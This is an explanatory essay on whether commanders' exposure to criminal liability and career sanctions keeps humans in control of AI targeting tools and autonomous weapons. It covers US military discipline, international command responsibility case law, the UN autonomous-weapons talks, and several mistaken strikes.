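# Command responsibility and career accountability as reasons for commanders to keep control of lethal decisions

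## What can happen to a commander when a decision goes wrong?

Command responsibility is the legal doctrine that makes a military superior criminally liable for his subordinates' crimes when he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Career accountability covers non-criminal consequences, such as a reprimand, removal from command or a missed promotion. Both are much older than military AI, but they matter to it because armed forces now use software that proposes targets and weapons that select targets unaided. An officer who could lose his career or his liberty over a wrongful death has a personal reason not to leave the choice to a machine he cannot explain. On an optimistic view, that reason will keep humans in control of lethal decisions even where treaties and policies do not. How strong the reason is depends first on what consequences a commander can actually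 face and who imposes them.

The U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026) defines a commander as a commissioned or warrant officer who, by rank and assignment, holds primary authority over a unit or a territory. A colonel who writes plans on a general's staff is not a commander, even though he outranks most of the army's commanders. Commanders are "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". They can divide up the work, give subordinates the authority to do it and hold them to account for it, but they keep overall responsibility.

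The practical case for holding a commander responsible for tasks he delegates is that he could otherwise escape responsibility by giving an order. He chooses who does what, trains his people and sets their limits, and they owe him obedience. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a captain who loses her command when her ship negligently collides, even though she was asleep in her cabin. On Filler's account, she loses it because she failed to build a crew that acts responsibly without her supervision, so not every failure would end her command.

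This rule makes a commander answerable for what happens in his unit, but it does not by itself make him guilty of a crime or send him to prison. The consequences depend on which of several procedures his superiors or a prosecutor start. The details differ between armies, and the US Army is a convenient example because its rules are public.

### The routes of accountability

In the most serious cases, a commander can be tried for war crimes at the International Criminal Court in The Hague under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. A prosecutor brings the case, and judges decide it on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), notes that the Statute requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act, and that both become hard to establish once a machine has made the choice. The Court acts only when national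 authorities are unwilling or genuinely unable to do so themselves, or when their proceedings are not genuine. The United States has never joined the Court, so an American officer would fall under its jurisdiction mainly for acts on a member state's territory. The Court is also slow. Belgian police arrested Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, in 2008 over crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic, and he was not acquitted on appeal until 2018.

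A court-martial is a military criminal trial that can end in prison and dismissal from the service, and the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. For most offences, a senior commander decides whether to send an officer to trial. For certain grave offences, including murder and manslaughter, independent military prosecutors in the Office of Special Trial Counsel now decide. After a strike that kills civilians, a manslaughter charge would therefore go to the prosecutors, while a charge of dereliction of duty on its own would stay with the commander. If the prosecutors drop a charge, the commander can still impose administrative punishment, according to the Army Times' *Army commanders will now have less power in some separation decisions*. The rules call for the trial to open within 120 days of the charges, not counting approved delays, but they set no such deadline for the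 investigation that comes before the charges.

Commanders can use non-judicial punishment for minor offences, roughly those that could not bring more than a year's confinement at trial. One officer hears and decides the case without the ordinary rules of evidence. The Department of Defense's *Nonjudicial Punishment Procedure* caps the punishment an accused officer can receive. Any commanding officer can restrict the accused to specified limits for up to 30 days. A general can extend that to 60 days, order arrest in quarters for up to 30 days, or take half the accused's pay for two months, and can add a written reprimand. The time limit is two years from the offence.

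The Army once required proof beyond reasonable doubt at this level too. An executive order lowered the standard to a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, according to the U.S. Army's *Executive order changing how military handles crime goes into effect this month*. Except aboard ship, the accused can refuse the proceeding and demand a court-martial. Jordan UCMJ Law's *What Is the Most Common Type of Military Discipline?* (2022), a defence firm's guide, explains that a trial restores the higher standard of proof but can bring heavier penalties.

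A reprimand is a written censure. A commander can issue one as non-judicial punishment or as an administrative measure, which does not count as punishment. Under the Department of Defense's procedure, administrative measures can address conduct that broke no law, and an officer who receives one has no right to demand a trial instead. The findings behind an administrative reprimand usually come from an internal investigation, where the standard of proof is only the greater weight of the evidence.

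The aftermath of a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021 shows that senior commanders hold this power. An inquiry found no violation of law and left any further consequences as "commander business". Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, let two senior commanders decide whether to recommend reprimands or demotions, and about three and a half months after the strike they had settled on none, according to the Boston Globe's *No US troops will be punished for deadly Kabul strike* (2021). Outsiders seldom learn even this much. The Pentagon's privacy rules keep administrative punishments out of public view, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon won't say if any commanders were fired for deadly attack*. Two years after gunmen killed three Americans at a base in Kenya, a reporter revealed that eight service members had received such punishments, but the Pentagon named none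 of them.

Relief, the removal of an officer from command, requires neither a trial nor an offence. Under U.S. Army policy, a superior can relieve a subordinate commander after losing confidence in his ability to command, whether because of misconduct, poor judgement or unfinished work. The superior can suspend the officer the same day, but needs written approval from the first general up the chain to make the removal final, unless he is a general himself. If the case rests on a formal investigation, the officer must have a chance to comment on the findings before the removal becomes final. Relief ranks low among the possible consequences because it is not legally a punishment. It may well hurt a colonel more than a non-judicial punishment such as sixty days of restriction, however, because he does not get the command back.

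A commander's promotion can stall before anyone has proved anything. When the Army investigates a soldier, it can place a "flag" on his record, which suspends promotion and other favourable personnel actions. The threshold is low, since under the U.S. Army's *Standardization of Investigation and Personnel Action Processes* (2025) information counts as credible if it would lead a reasonable official to inquire further, even when it falls short of a preponderance of the evidence. Commanders above a certain level can now lift the effect of a flag case by case, but not for a soldier under investigation for a grave offence reserved to the independent prosecutors.

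The delay can do lasting harm. In Task & Purpose's *Army will look for false accusations, consider 'credibility' in misconduct cases*, Daniel Conway, a lawyer who defends service members, said a typical investigation takes four to six months. Robert Capovilla, another defense lawyer, called the career damage from a long flag irreversible even for those who win their cases. Both men earn their living defending the accused and may overstate the harm, but a flag can do permanent damage. A colonel whom the Army does not select for general must ordinarily retire at thirty years' service, and one who misses a selection round while flagged may not get another.

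Each step down this ladder requires less proof and allows faster action. The time needed can range from a decade for a case in The Hague to less than a day for a suspension. But a superior has to be willing to act. Nine months after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, the Army's inquiry recommended no discipline. The inquiry was meant to establish facts, not wrongdoing, according to the Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*.

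### Autonomous weapons, decision support and opacity

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such a weapon can be simple. The Lieber Institute post counts naval and land mines, which are triggered by pressure or a magnetic field, among the oldest examples. Autonomy also comes in degrees. In a semi-autonomous system, the operator decides whether to fire. A supervised system acts on its own, but a human can step in. A fully autonomous system finds and engages targets without human involvement. Loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop, which circle over an area and attack when something meets preset conditions, are hard to place in any one of these categories.

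A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to approve, and does not fire weapons itself. The key difference for accountability is this approval, because it puts an identifiable person between the system's output and the explosion. But that person may contribute little to the decision. Filler worries about officers who treat a recommendation as a determination, so that the system ends up making the decision without anyone having chosen that change.

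Either kind can be opaque, meaning that its users cannot reconstruct why it produced a given output. The usual cause is machine learning. Programmers write a conventional targeting rule line by line, and anyone with access can read it. A deep neural network's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical weights adjusted during training, and no single weight stands for a reason, so even its developers may not be able to say why it scored one house above another. A system is also opaque to the officer using it if its training data are classified or belong to a contractor, even if an engineer could explain it. In *Navigating the Minefield*, Bell (2025), a US Army colonel writing for the Army War College, treats a system's interpretability as part of what human control means, alongside situational awareness, the ability to intervene and clear accountability.

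Filler is less troubled by opacity itself. He argues that human judgement under fire is opaque too, and that a machine that logs its inputs may leave a better record than a frightened lieutenant. He would want a system to behave predictably where the commander means to use it. His point is fair, but a log of inputs doesn't explain why a decision was made, while a colonel can at least ask the lieutenant for his reasons.

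### The argument in six conditions

A hypothetical colonel commands a brigade of some 4,000 soldiers in a city where enemy fighters live among civilians. A contractor offers him a targeting tool that uses drone video, intercepted radio traffic and records of earlier strikes to produce a ranked list of buildings. Each building has a score out of 100 for the likelihood that fighters are using it, with no explanation. The tool lists forty targets in a minute, while his staff needs three hours to prepare one by hand. He can reject the tool, have his staff check every entry from scratch, let a duty officer approve the high scores on sight, or connect the list to loitering munitions that attack anything scoring above 95. Only the last option would involve using an autonomous weapon.

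Suppose the colonel lets the duty officer approve strikes on sight, and a house that the tool scored at 97 turns out to hold a family. The argument from self-interest is that the colonel will foresee this outcome and its consequences for him, and so will tightly restrict the tool or refuse to use it. Six things have to be true for that argument to work.

1. The commander is liable to sanction. Some law or regulation must reach the colonel for these deaths, although he neither picked the house nor approved the strike. The criminal routes might close, if no one committed a crime that he could have prevented, and still leave him open to relief or a reprimand.

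2. Sanctions are likely enough to matter. A penalty that exists on paper, and that no colonel he knows has ever suffered, will not weigh much at the moment of choice. His sense of the odds comes from what he has seen happen to other officers, and he may see little of it when reprimands stay private.

3. Sanctions fall on error more than on inaction. The colonel can also fail in the other direction. Say he refuses the tool, and a rocket crew in a building it would have listed kills twelve of his soldiers. If that ends his career as surely as the dead family would, fear gives him no reason to prefer refusal, and if it ends his career more surely, fear tells him to switch the tool on. Filler makes the moral counterpart of this point: a commander who turns down a more discriminating system to keep his hands clean accepts avoidable deaths.

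4. Officers respond to sanctions. The colonel must have his own exposure in mind when he decides, and must react to it by keeping hold of the judgement. He might instead react by collecting signatures. Or he might hardly think of himself at all, with soldiers under fire and a superior on the radio. An officer who would have checked every target anyway, out of conscience, does not help the argument either, since the threat changed nothing he did.

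5. Blame cannot pass to a machine, a maker or an approving office. After the strike the colonel will point out that the score was 97, that the contractor had tested the software and that an office in Washington had cleared it, perhaps under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. If his superiors accept this, the tool protects him. Filler calls the temptation a "moral car wash", in which layers of computation make a killing feel technically authorised and no longer anyone's own. An officer who fears blame would then have a motive to delegate more, because a bad call of his own would leave him with nobody to point to.

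6. The commander really chooses how much to delegate. The colonel's fear can shape only what is his to decide. His division headquarters may already have ordered every brigade to use the tool, and cut the staff who used to prepare targets by hand. Forty names then arrive each minute with two officers on shift to look at them. He can be as frightened of a court-martial as anyone could wish, and the duty officer will still be approving houses on sight.

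## Is a commander criminally liable for what an autonomous weapon does?

A prosecutor could try to convict the colonel over the family's deaths in two ways. She could argue that the deaths were his own crime, because he ordered the attack or launched the weapon. Or she could rely on command responsibility and argue that he failed to control the person or weapon that carried out the attack.

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon to do deliberate harm can be held directly liable. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, give the case of an officer who launches an autonomous weapon to kill civilians, or who knows that it will kill them in the ordinary course of events. He commits the war crime of attacking civilians, just as if he had used a rifle. Direct liability is harder to establish if he sends the weapon into a changing environment where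 it picks its own targets and picks the wrong ones, a result he neither intended nor knew would happen. At the International Criminal Court, the direct case will then usually fail, because the Court does not accept recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, in place of intent or knowledge. Buchan and Tsagourias write about cyber weapons, but the legal elements they analyze are the same for a munition.

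That leaves command responsibility, which can reach a commander who intended nothing.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, was the first treaty to set out the doctrine of command responsibility. Under Article 87, states must require commanders to make sure their troops know the law, to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86, a superior can be punished for a subordinate's breach if he failed to take all feasible measures to stop it when he knew of it, or had information that should have let him conclude that it was happening or about to happen.

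The International Criminal Court applies the version of command responsibility in Article 28 of the Rome Statute. A commander is liable only if he had effective command and control over the forces that committed the crimes, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to refer them for prosecution.

Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, whatever the commander's formal position. The trial judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, the Congolese militia leader, listed signs of such control, including the power to issue orders and have them obeyed, to discipline and replace people, to send forces into combat and withdraw them, and to control their weapons and communications. Formal rank creates only a presumption of control, which the defence can rebut.

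Article 28 also requires that the crimes occurred "as a result" of the commander's failure to exercise proper control, but judges disagree about what this means. The trial chamber in Bemba thought the requirement was met if the crimes would not have happened without the failure, but it did not make that the only test. Other judges required only a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes, and two appeal judges thought no causal link was needed.

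There is a more basic disagreement about what the commander is guilty of. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2005 *Halilović* judgment that a commander is responsible for his own failure to act, in proportion to the gravity of his subordinates' crimes. The wording of the Rome Statute makes him responsible "for" the crimes themselves. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the tribunal's view. The choice mostly affects the name of the offence and the sentence when human subordinates commit a massacre, but it may decide whether there is a case at all when a machine does the killing, because a machine has no guilt and the commander can hardly share in it.

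### How the knowledge standard moved

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, while Japanese troops killed tens of thousands of civilians in Manila and elsewhere. An American military commission convicted him in December 1945 of failing to control them, without explicitly finding that he had ordered the killings or known of them. He argued that he had lost contact with many of his units. The US Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority in February 1946, and the Army hanged him that month. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, pointing out that American forces had done everything they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and that the United States had then prosecuted him for losing control of his troops. Lawyers still dispute whether the case established liability without knowledge, and later international tribunals have not gone that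 far.

Twenty-five years later the United States applied a much milder rule to one of its own officers. Captain Ernest Medina commanded the infantry company that murdered several hundred Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in March 1968. At his court-martial in 1971, the military judge instructed the panel that being nearby did not make Medina guilty. He was guilty only if he actually knew that his men were killing civilians, or were about to, and failed to act. The panel acquitted him. The judge's instruction was narrower than the Army's 1956 field manual, under which a commander was also responsible for crimes he should have known about from reports or by other means.

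The Yugoslav tribunal took a position between these positions in the case of Zdravko Mucić, whom it convicted as commander of the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. On appeal in 2001, the judges explained that a superior "had reason to know" of crimes only if general information available to him put him on notice, even if it did not describe the particular crime. They refused to punish a superior merely for failing to seek out such information.

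The Rome Statute's phrase "should have known" appears to require more of a commander. In 2009, the pre-trial judges in Bemba's case read it as a duty to find out what one's troops are doing, even without any warning. On that reading, negligence is enough for liability. The trial didn't test this reading, because the judges who convicted Bemba in 2016 found that he had known about the murders, rapes and pillaging.

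In 2018 the appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two, mainly because of the measures he had taken. He had set up inquiries and put a few soldiers on trial, which the trial judges had dismissed as inadequate. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a commander whose troops were fighting in another country. In the majority's view, a commander has to do what is reasonable in his circumstances, and a court should not simply list, with hindsight, what he might have done.

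The colonel's ignorance could therefore be a complete defence under the Medina instruction. Under Čelebići it could be a defence if no warning had reached him, and at the International Criminal Court it might not be a defence.

### What changes for an American officer

The United States has not joined the Court or ratified Additional Protocol I. In practice, an American colonel would face the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the US armed forces, which has no general offence of command responsibility. The Military Commissions Act of 2009 does contain the broad version, in which a superior who "should have known" counts as a party to the crime, but it applies to foreign enemy fighters, not to American officers.

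A prosecutor would have to charge the colonel with an ordinary offence. Article 77 of the Code makes him a party to someone else's crime if he ordered it, helped with it, or had a duty to intervene and held back to encourage it. Article 92 punishes dereliction of duty, which can include simple neglect. Article 119 covers involuntary manslaughter, including killing through culpable negligence, which is a disregard for foreseeable consequences.

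This is a gap in American law when soldiers commit a massacre, as Medina's acquittal suggests, but it may help the prosecutor when a machine does the killing. Neither dereliction nor manslaughter requires a guilty subordinate, so she can focus on what the colonel himself did when he connected the list to the munitions, without asking whether a munition can commit a crime.

### Can a machine be a subordinate?

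Article 28 of the Rome Statute does require a commander to ask what her forces are doing. Nobody disputes that command responsibility applies when soldiers use an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime and their commander lets them. The dispute is over whether it applies when the weapon carries out an unlawful attack and the soldiers did nothing wrong.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the weapon itself can count as a subordinate. A soldier who makes independent decisions is still a subordinate, because he works inside a system through which his commander gives orders, receives reports and corrects mistakes. An autonomous weapon also works inside such a system, since the commander can give it a task, restrict its targets, monitor it, withdraw it and replace it. The commander controls it by technical means rather than the personal and institutional means used for soldiers, but most of the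 signs of control that the Bemba judges listed still apply.

Whether a commander has effective control over an autonomous weapon depends on its design. He has it if he can watch the weapon in real time and call it off, but he may not if the weapon decides too fast for him to follow or operates where he cannot reach it. One example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site. Natanz had no connection to the internet, so nobody could call the worm back once it was inside.

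Malfunction is different from disobedience. If a militia ignores its leader's orders, that is evidence that he lacked control. On this view, a commander does not lose control in the same way when a weapon misreads a scene, because it is still carrying out his order, though badly. Buchan and Tsagourias make an exception for a rogue weapon, one that pursues its own goal outside the framework of command. The commander no longer controls such a weapon, so he does not bear command responsibility for what it does. A defence lawyer would presumably try to argue that every strange failure falls under this exception.

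In very exceptional cases, they say, a programmer outside the chain of command could also count as a commander, sharing control and therefore liability, if he feeds the weapon its scenarios while the commander decides when to use it. Command responsibility does not cover manufacturers, developers or the officials who authorised the weapon, although other laws may. The colonel therefore could not shift this liability to the contractor or the office in Washington, but he could still argue that their assurances made his own conduct reasonable.

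The comparison between weapon and soldier is a good one, but Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly, forbids extending it by analogy and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. Article 28 uses the word "forces", which readers in 1998 took to mean people. A court could extend the word to weapons, but a cautious prosecutor would not want her only case to depend on that.

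### Can a machine commit the underlying crime?

Command responsibility applies only if there was a crime that the commander failed to prevent, and most war crimes require a mental element such as intent. A munition that kills a family has no intent in any ordinary sense, so there may be no underlying crime for which to hold the commander responsible.

Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways around this problem. The first is to argue that the machine does meet the legal definition of intent. The Rome Statute defines intent towards a consequence partly as awareness that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. On this argument, a weapon is aware enough if it recognises a target and its code specifies that a strike will destroy the target. That seems too broad, because a modern sea mine that recognises the sound of a particular class of ship would then come close to having intentions.

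They prefer to separate the wrongful act from the guilty mind. Suppose a soldier with a severe mental impairment kills civilians. He may have a defence, but the killing was still wrongful, and the commander who stood by is still liable for not preventing it. If a soldier kills a civilian in justified self-defence, there was no wrongful act for the commander to prevent. An autonomous weapon that attacks civilians resembles the impaired soldier. They add that a commander must act before a crime is complete and need not know who the perpetrators are, so his duty cannot depend on proof of their mental state.

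This works best for acts that are wrong on any view. In an interview for WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, worries that autonomous weapons will fail to distinguish a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. If a weapon kills a man with his hands up, the act can be called wrongful without establishing anyone's state of mind.

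It works less well for the house that scored 97. The law of targeting depends heavily on what the attacker believed and expected. A strike breaks the rule of proportionality if the civilian harm the attacker expected was excessive compared with the military advantage he anticipated. A reasonable mistake about who is in a house may not break any rule. Without an attacker's beliefs and expectations to examine, a court can't tell from the destroyed house alone whether there was a crime. It would have to look for them in a human being, most likely the colonel, and that leads back to direct liability.

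The same difficulty arises when a person approves the strike. The duty officer is the colonel's subordinate, but if he honestly took the score of 97 as proof that fighters were present, he did not intend to attack civilians. On the usual reading, he then committed no war crime, so the colonel has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

### How large is the responsibility gap?

A responsibility gap arises when harm is done and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described it in 2004 for learning machines in general, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argued that the programmer cannot foresee what the weapon will learn to do, the commander does not control its choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unjust, because in his view a just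 war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

Human Rights Watch turned this into a legal argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It conceded that a commander who intends a massacre is guilty, but argued that command responsibility otherwise fails at nearly every step. A robot cannot commit a crime because it has no mental state. The commander will often have no way of knowing what it is about to do, and he cannot punish it afterwards. Lawsuits would not provide accountability either, because American law largely protects the military and its contractors from them. Human Rights Watch still holds this view, and its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, lists "erosion of accountability" among the dangers.

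Buchan and Tsagourias would close much of the gap by extending the doctrine, though they accept that the most autonomous weapons put it under serious strain. They address the problem of punishing a machine by pointing to the duty in Article 28 to "repress", which the Bemba judges took to include restraining and holding back. A commander can restrain a machine by having the fault patched, having the weapon reprogrammed or withdrawing it from the field. Matthew Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) uses the doctrine as a model for defining what meaningful human control over a weapon should require.

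A third group thinks the gap was overstated. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, argues in his 2016 reply to Human Rights Watch, subtitled *Much Ado About Nothing?*, that existing military law already applies to people who misuse a weapon, however autonomous it is. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, is also sceptical of the gap. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), starts from how armies already share responsibility. Commanders set limits on a soldier's actions and are partly responsible for what he does within them. If they set the limits on an autonomous weapon, they are responsible for those limits too, along with the developers and the civilian leaders who chose to field it.

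A commander's criminal liability depends largely on how the deaths happened. If a commander carefully uses a well-tested autonomous weapon and it kills a family through a failure nobody could have predicted, no one goes to prison. The same is true when a careful pilot kills a family through a reasonable mistake, because criminal law does not punish honest accidents. Autonomous weapons therefore do not create this gap in liability.

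The case of the man with his hands up is harder for the sceptics. When a soldier shoots a prisoner, the soldier is guilty of murder and the commander's liability is additional, but when a machine does it, the only possible offender is a commander who was at most careless. That is a lesser offence and harder to prove, and it may not exist at the International Criminal Court. If the colonel had known that the munitions sometimes attacked people who were surrendering, and used them anyway because he thought it unlikely that day, he would have been reckless, which is less than the Court requires for direct liability.

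Other courts accept a less culpable state of mind. The Yugoslav tribunal held in *Galić* (2003), a case about the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, that the crime of wilfully attacking civilians covers recklessness. National manslaughter laws commonly require even less. The gap is therefore widest at the International Criminal Court and narrower in national courts when authorities bring the case, which they seldom do.

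Under international law, direct liability requires the commander to be nearly certain of the result, while the "should have known" standard for command responsibility may require only negligence. If a court accepted the weapon as a subordinate, it could convict a careless commander of failing to control it but could not convict a reckless one of launching it. Buchan and Tsagourias partly avoid this odd result by treating the failure to control the weapon as a dereliction of duty, which is less serious than the crime itself. The oddity is still a reason to expect judges to hesitate before extending command responsibility to weapons.

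### Does opacity help the commander or hurt him?

An officer who uses a system he can't explain may face higher or lower legal risk, depending on what the prosecutor has to prove about his state of mind. The argument from self-interest assumes that the risk is higher.

If a prosecutor has to prove actual knowledge, an opaque system helps the commander. Buchan and Tsagourias describe a weapon that reports each target to its commander before attacking. If the report shows a civilian target and the commander does nothing, a court can infer that he knew. It cannot easily infer this if the reports are incomplete, unintelligible or too many to read, or if the weapon fires a fraction of a second after sending them. For example, a tool might list forty buildings a minute and give only a score for each. The operator of an autonomous weapon may know even less. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to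 regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that he may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

Under a "should have known" standard, the same ignorance can count against a commander. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that he cannot excuse himself by saying he doesn't understand the technology, because a responsible commander learns what his weapons can and cannot do. He has to scrutinise the system's output before acting on it. He should install an available upgrade that distinguishes civilians better, and should not let software update itself in ways that might make the weapon less lawful. Above all, a reasonable commander does not deploy a weapon that he has no control over, cannot reliably predict, or has not tested, and a prosecutor could use that standard against the colonel.

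But they also allow that a commander is only expected to know what a reasonable commander would. If a weapon learns and adapts in a new environment, it may be unreasonable to expect him to foresee every way it could go wrong. He doesn't have to test every line of code, and he is not liable if he examined the information properly and reached a reasonable but false conclusion. Each of these allowances protects him more when the system is more opaque.

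These two lines of argument are easier to reconcile if one separates not knowing why a system works from not knowing how well it works. The colonel can't say why a house scored 97, but he can find out how often houses with that score hold fighters, in this kind of city and with this kind of data. If tests put the figure at 99 in 100 and he kept to the conditions of the test, he would probably not be convicted for being unable to explain the score. If nobody had measured it and he connected the list to the munitions anyway, being unable to explain the score would make his position worse, because he had no other basis for trusting it. An American prosecutor trying to prove culpable negligence would similarly ask what basis he had for trusting the score.

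The colonel's risk also grows after the first unexpected failure. He can most easily call that one unforeseeable, but afterwards he is on notice. Buchan and Tsagourias would also count a misidentification during a training exercise, a technical report of a software defect, or even press coverage of a weapon's erratic behaviour as notice. The warning need not describe the exact failure that follows. Such notice would satisfy both the Čelebići standard and the Rome Statute's, so by the third wrong house, ignorance would protect the colonel in almost no court.

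Notice of a weapon's unlawful attacks might also pass to the commander's successor. International tribunals have refused to hold a new commander liable for crimes that troops committed before he took over. Buchan and Tsagourias think that is wrong, and that an officer who inherits a weapon with a known record of unlawful attacks must have it reassessed, reprogrammed or withdrawn. If he keeps using it without doing so and it attacks civilians again, they think he could face charges for the new crimes even under existing law. US brigade commanders usually hold their posts for about two years, so a weapon in long use would come under several commanders.

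One drawback of an actual-knowledge standard is that an officer who never reads a weapon's error reports is safer from prosecution than one who does. American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, which limits this protection, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer avoided the reports deliberately and wasn't just too busy to read them.

Criminal law therefore mainly gives a commander reason to avoid untested tools and to restrict the ones he uses by place, time and type of target. It gives him less reason to avoid tools just because they are opaque. A commander who feared prosecution could satisfy the law by keeping test results on file and still let the duty officer approve strikes without examining them.

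### What the UN talks have settled

States could remove some of this uncertainty by treaty. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems drafted elements for a possible instrument.

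The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, had a section on accountability. It said that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons at all times, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It required states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and to have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents. The draft thus ruled out holding the machine responsible, which hardly any lawyer proposes. It did not specify whether a machine is a subordinate or how much a commander must know, so it left open which human is responsible and what must be proved.

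Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the sentence about machines but insisted that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This follows from current law, because command responsibility does not apply to a commander who lacks effective control.

The dispute over a different paragraph mattered more for opaque systems. The July 2026 draft of the group's final report still required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supported these requirements in a working paper, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep them. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group adopted its report by consensus in early September without them. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States,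 among others, for weakening the text. If the requirements had survived and become binding, a prosecutor could have argued that fielding an unexplainable weapon was itself a breach.

Measures on responsibility and accountability survived in some form. An unofficial transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, named them among the agreed elements when he presented the report. But the elements are not binding. In another United Nations transcript, from shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It added that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law and did not require constant human control of a weapon.

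At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, WGCU reported, while at least fifty countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Until states agree on binding rules, a court trying the colonel would have to rely on existing treaties, its own national law and a handful of judgments about human troops.

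## How often are commanders punished for deaths they could have prevented?

Three mistaken strikes between 2015 and 2024 killed 59 civilians, by the usual counts: an American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, an American drone strike in Kabul and an Israeli drone strike on aid workers in Gaza. In March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a thinly protected post in Kuwait. These are among the best-documented cases of deaths that commanders might have prevented, and no officer is known to have been tried over any of them. Some officers lost their positions and others received reprimands, but no one is known to have been penalized over Kabul or Kuwait. A colonel who judges his own risk by what has happened to other officers will have cases like these in mind.

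### Three mistaken strikes

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The charity counted 42 dead, and the military's investigators confirmed at least 30. The hospital was on a no-strike list, and nobody had fired from it. The crew was looking for a different building, held by the Taliban. Afghan forces had supplied the right coordinates, but an onboard system malfunctioned and directed the crew to an open field, according to Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016). One crew member identified the right building, but the gunship still attacked the hospital.

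After the attack on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, a summary memo from CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, identified 16 service members whose conduct might deserve punishment. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reports that the 16 included a two-star general, the aircrew and special forces soldiers. One officer was suspended from command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two to retraining. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Service Members Disciplined for Kunduz Strike* puts the number sent home higher, at five.

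The two senior commanders who considered discipline for the American strike in Kabul in August 2021 recommended none. Analysts had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bombing. He worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed ten people, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, had already called it an honest mistake, although he found errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss.

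The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) punished five officers within days of killing seven World Central Kitchen workers in Gaza on 1 April 2024. Its drones hit three of the charity's vehicles after troops saw a gunman on an aid truck and concluded that Hamas had taken over the convoy. According to Israel Hayom's *IDF dismisses 2 officers over deadly drone strikes on aid workers* (2024), a colonel approved the strikes on the word of one major, who had watched grainy drone video and wrongly thought that someone in the convoy was armed. The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) called the strikes a serious violation of the army's procedures. The IDF's chief dismissed the major and the colonel, a reservist who was the brigade's chief of staff, and formally reprimanded the commanders of the brigade, the division and Southern Command.

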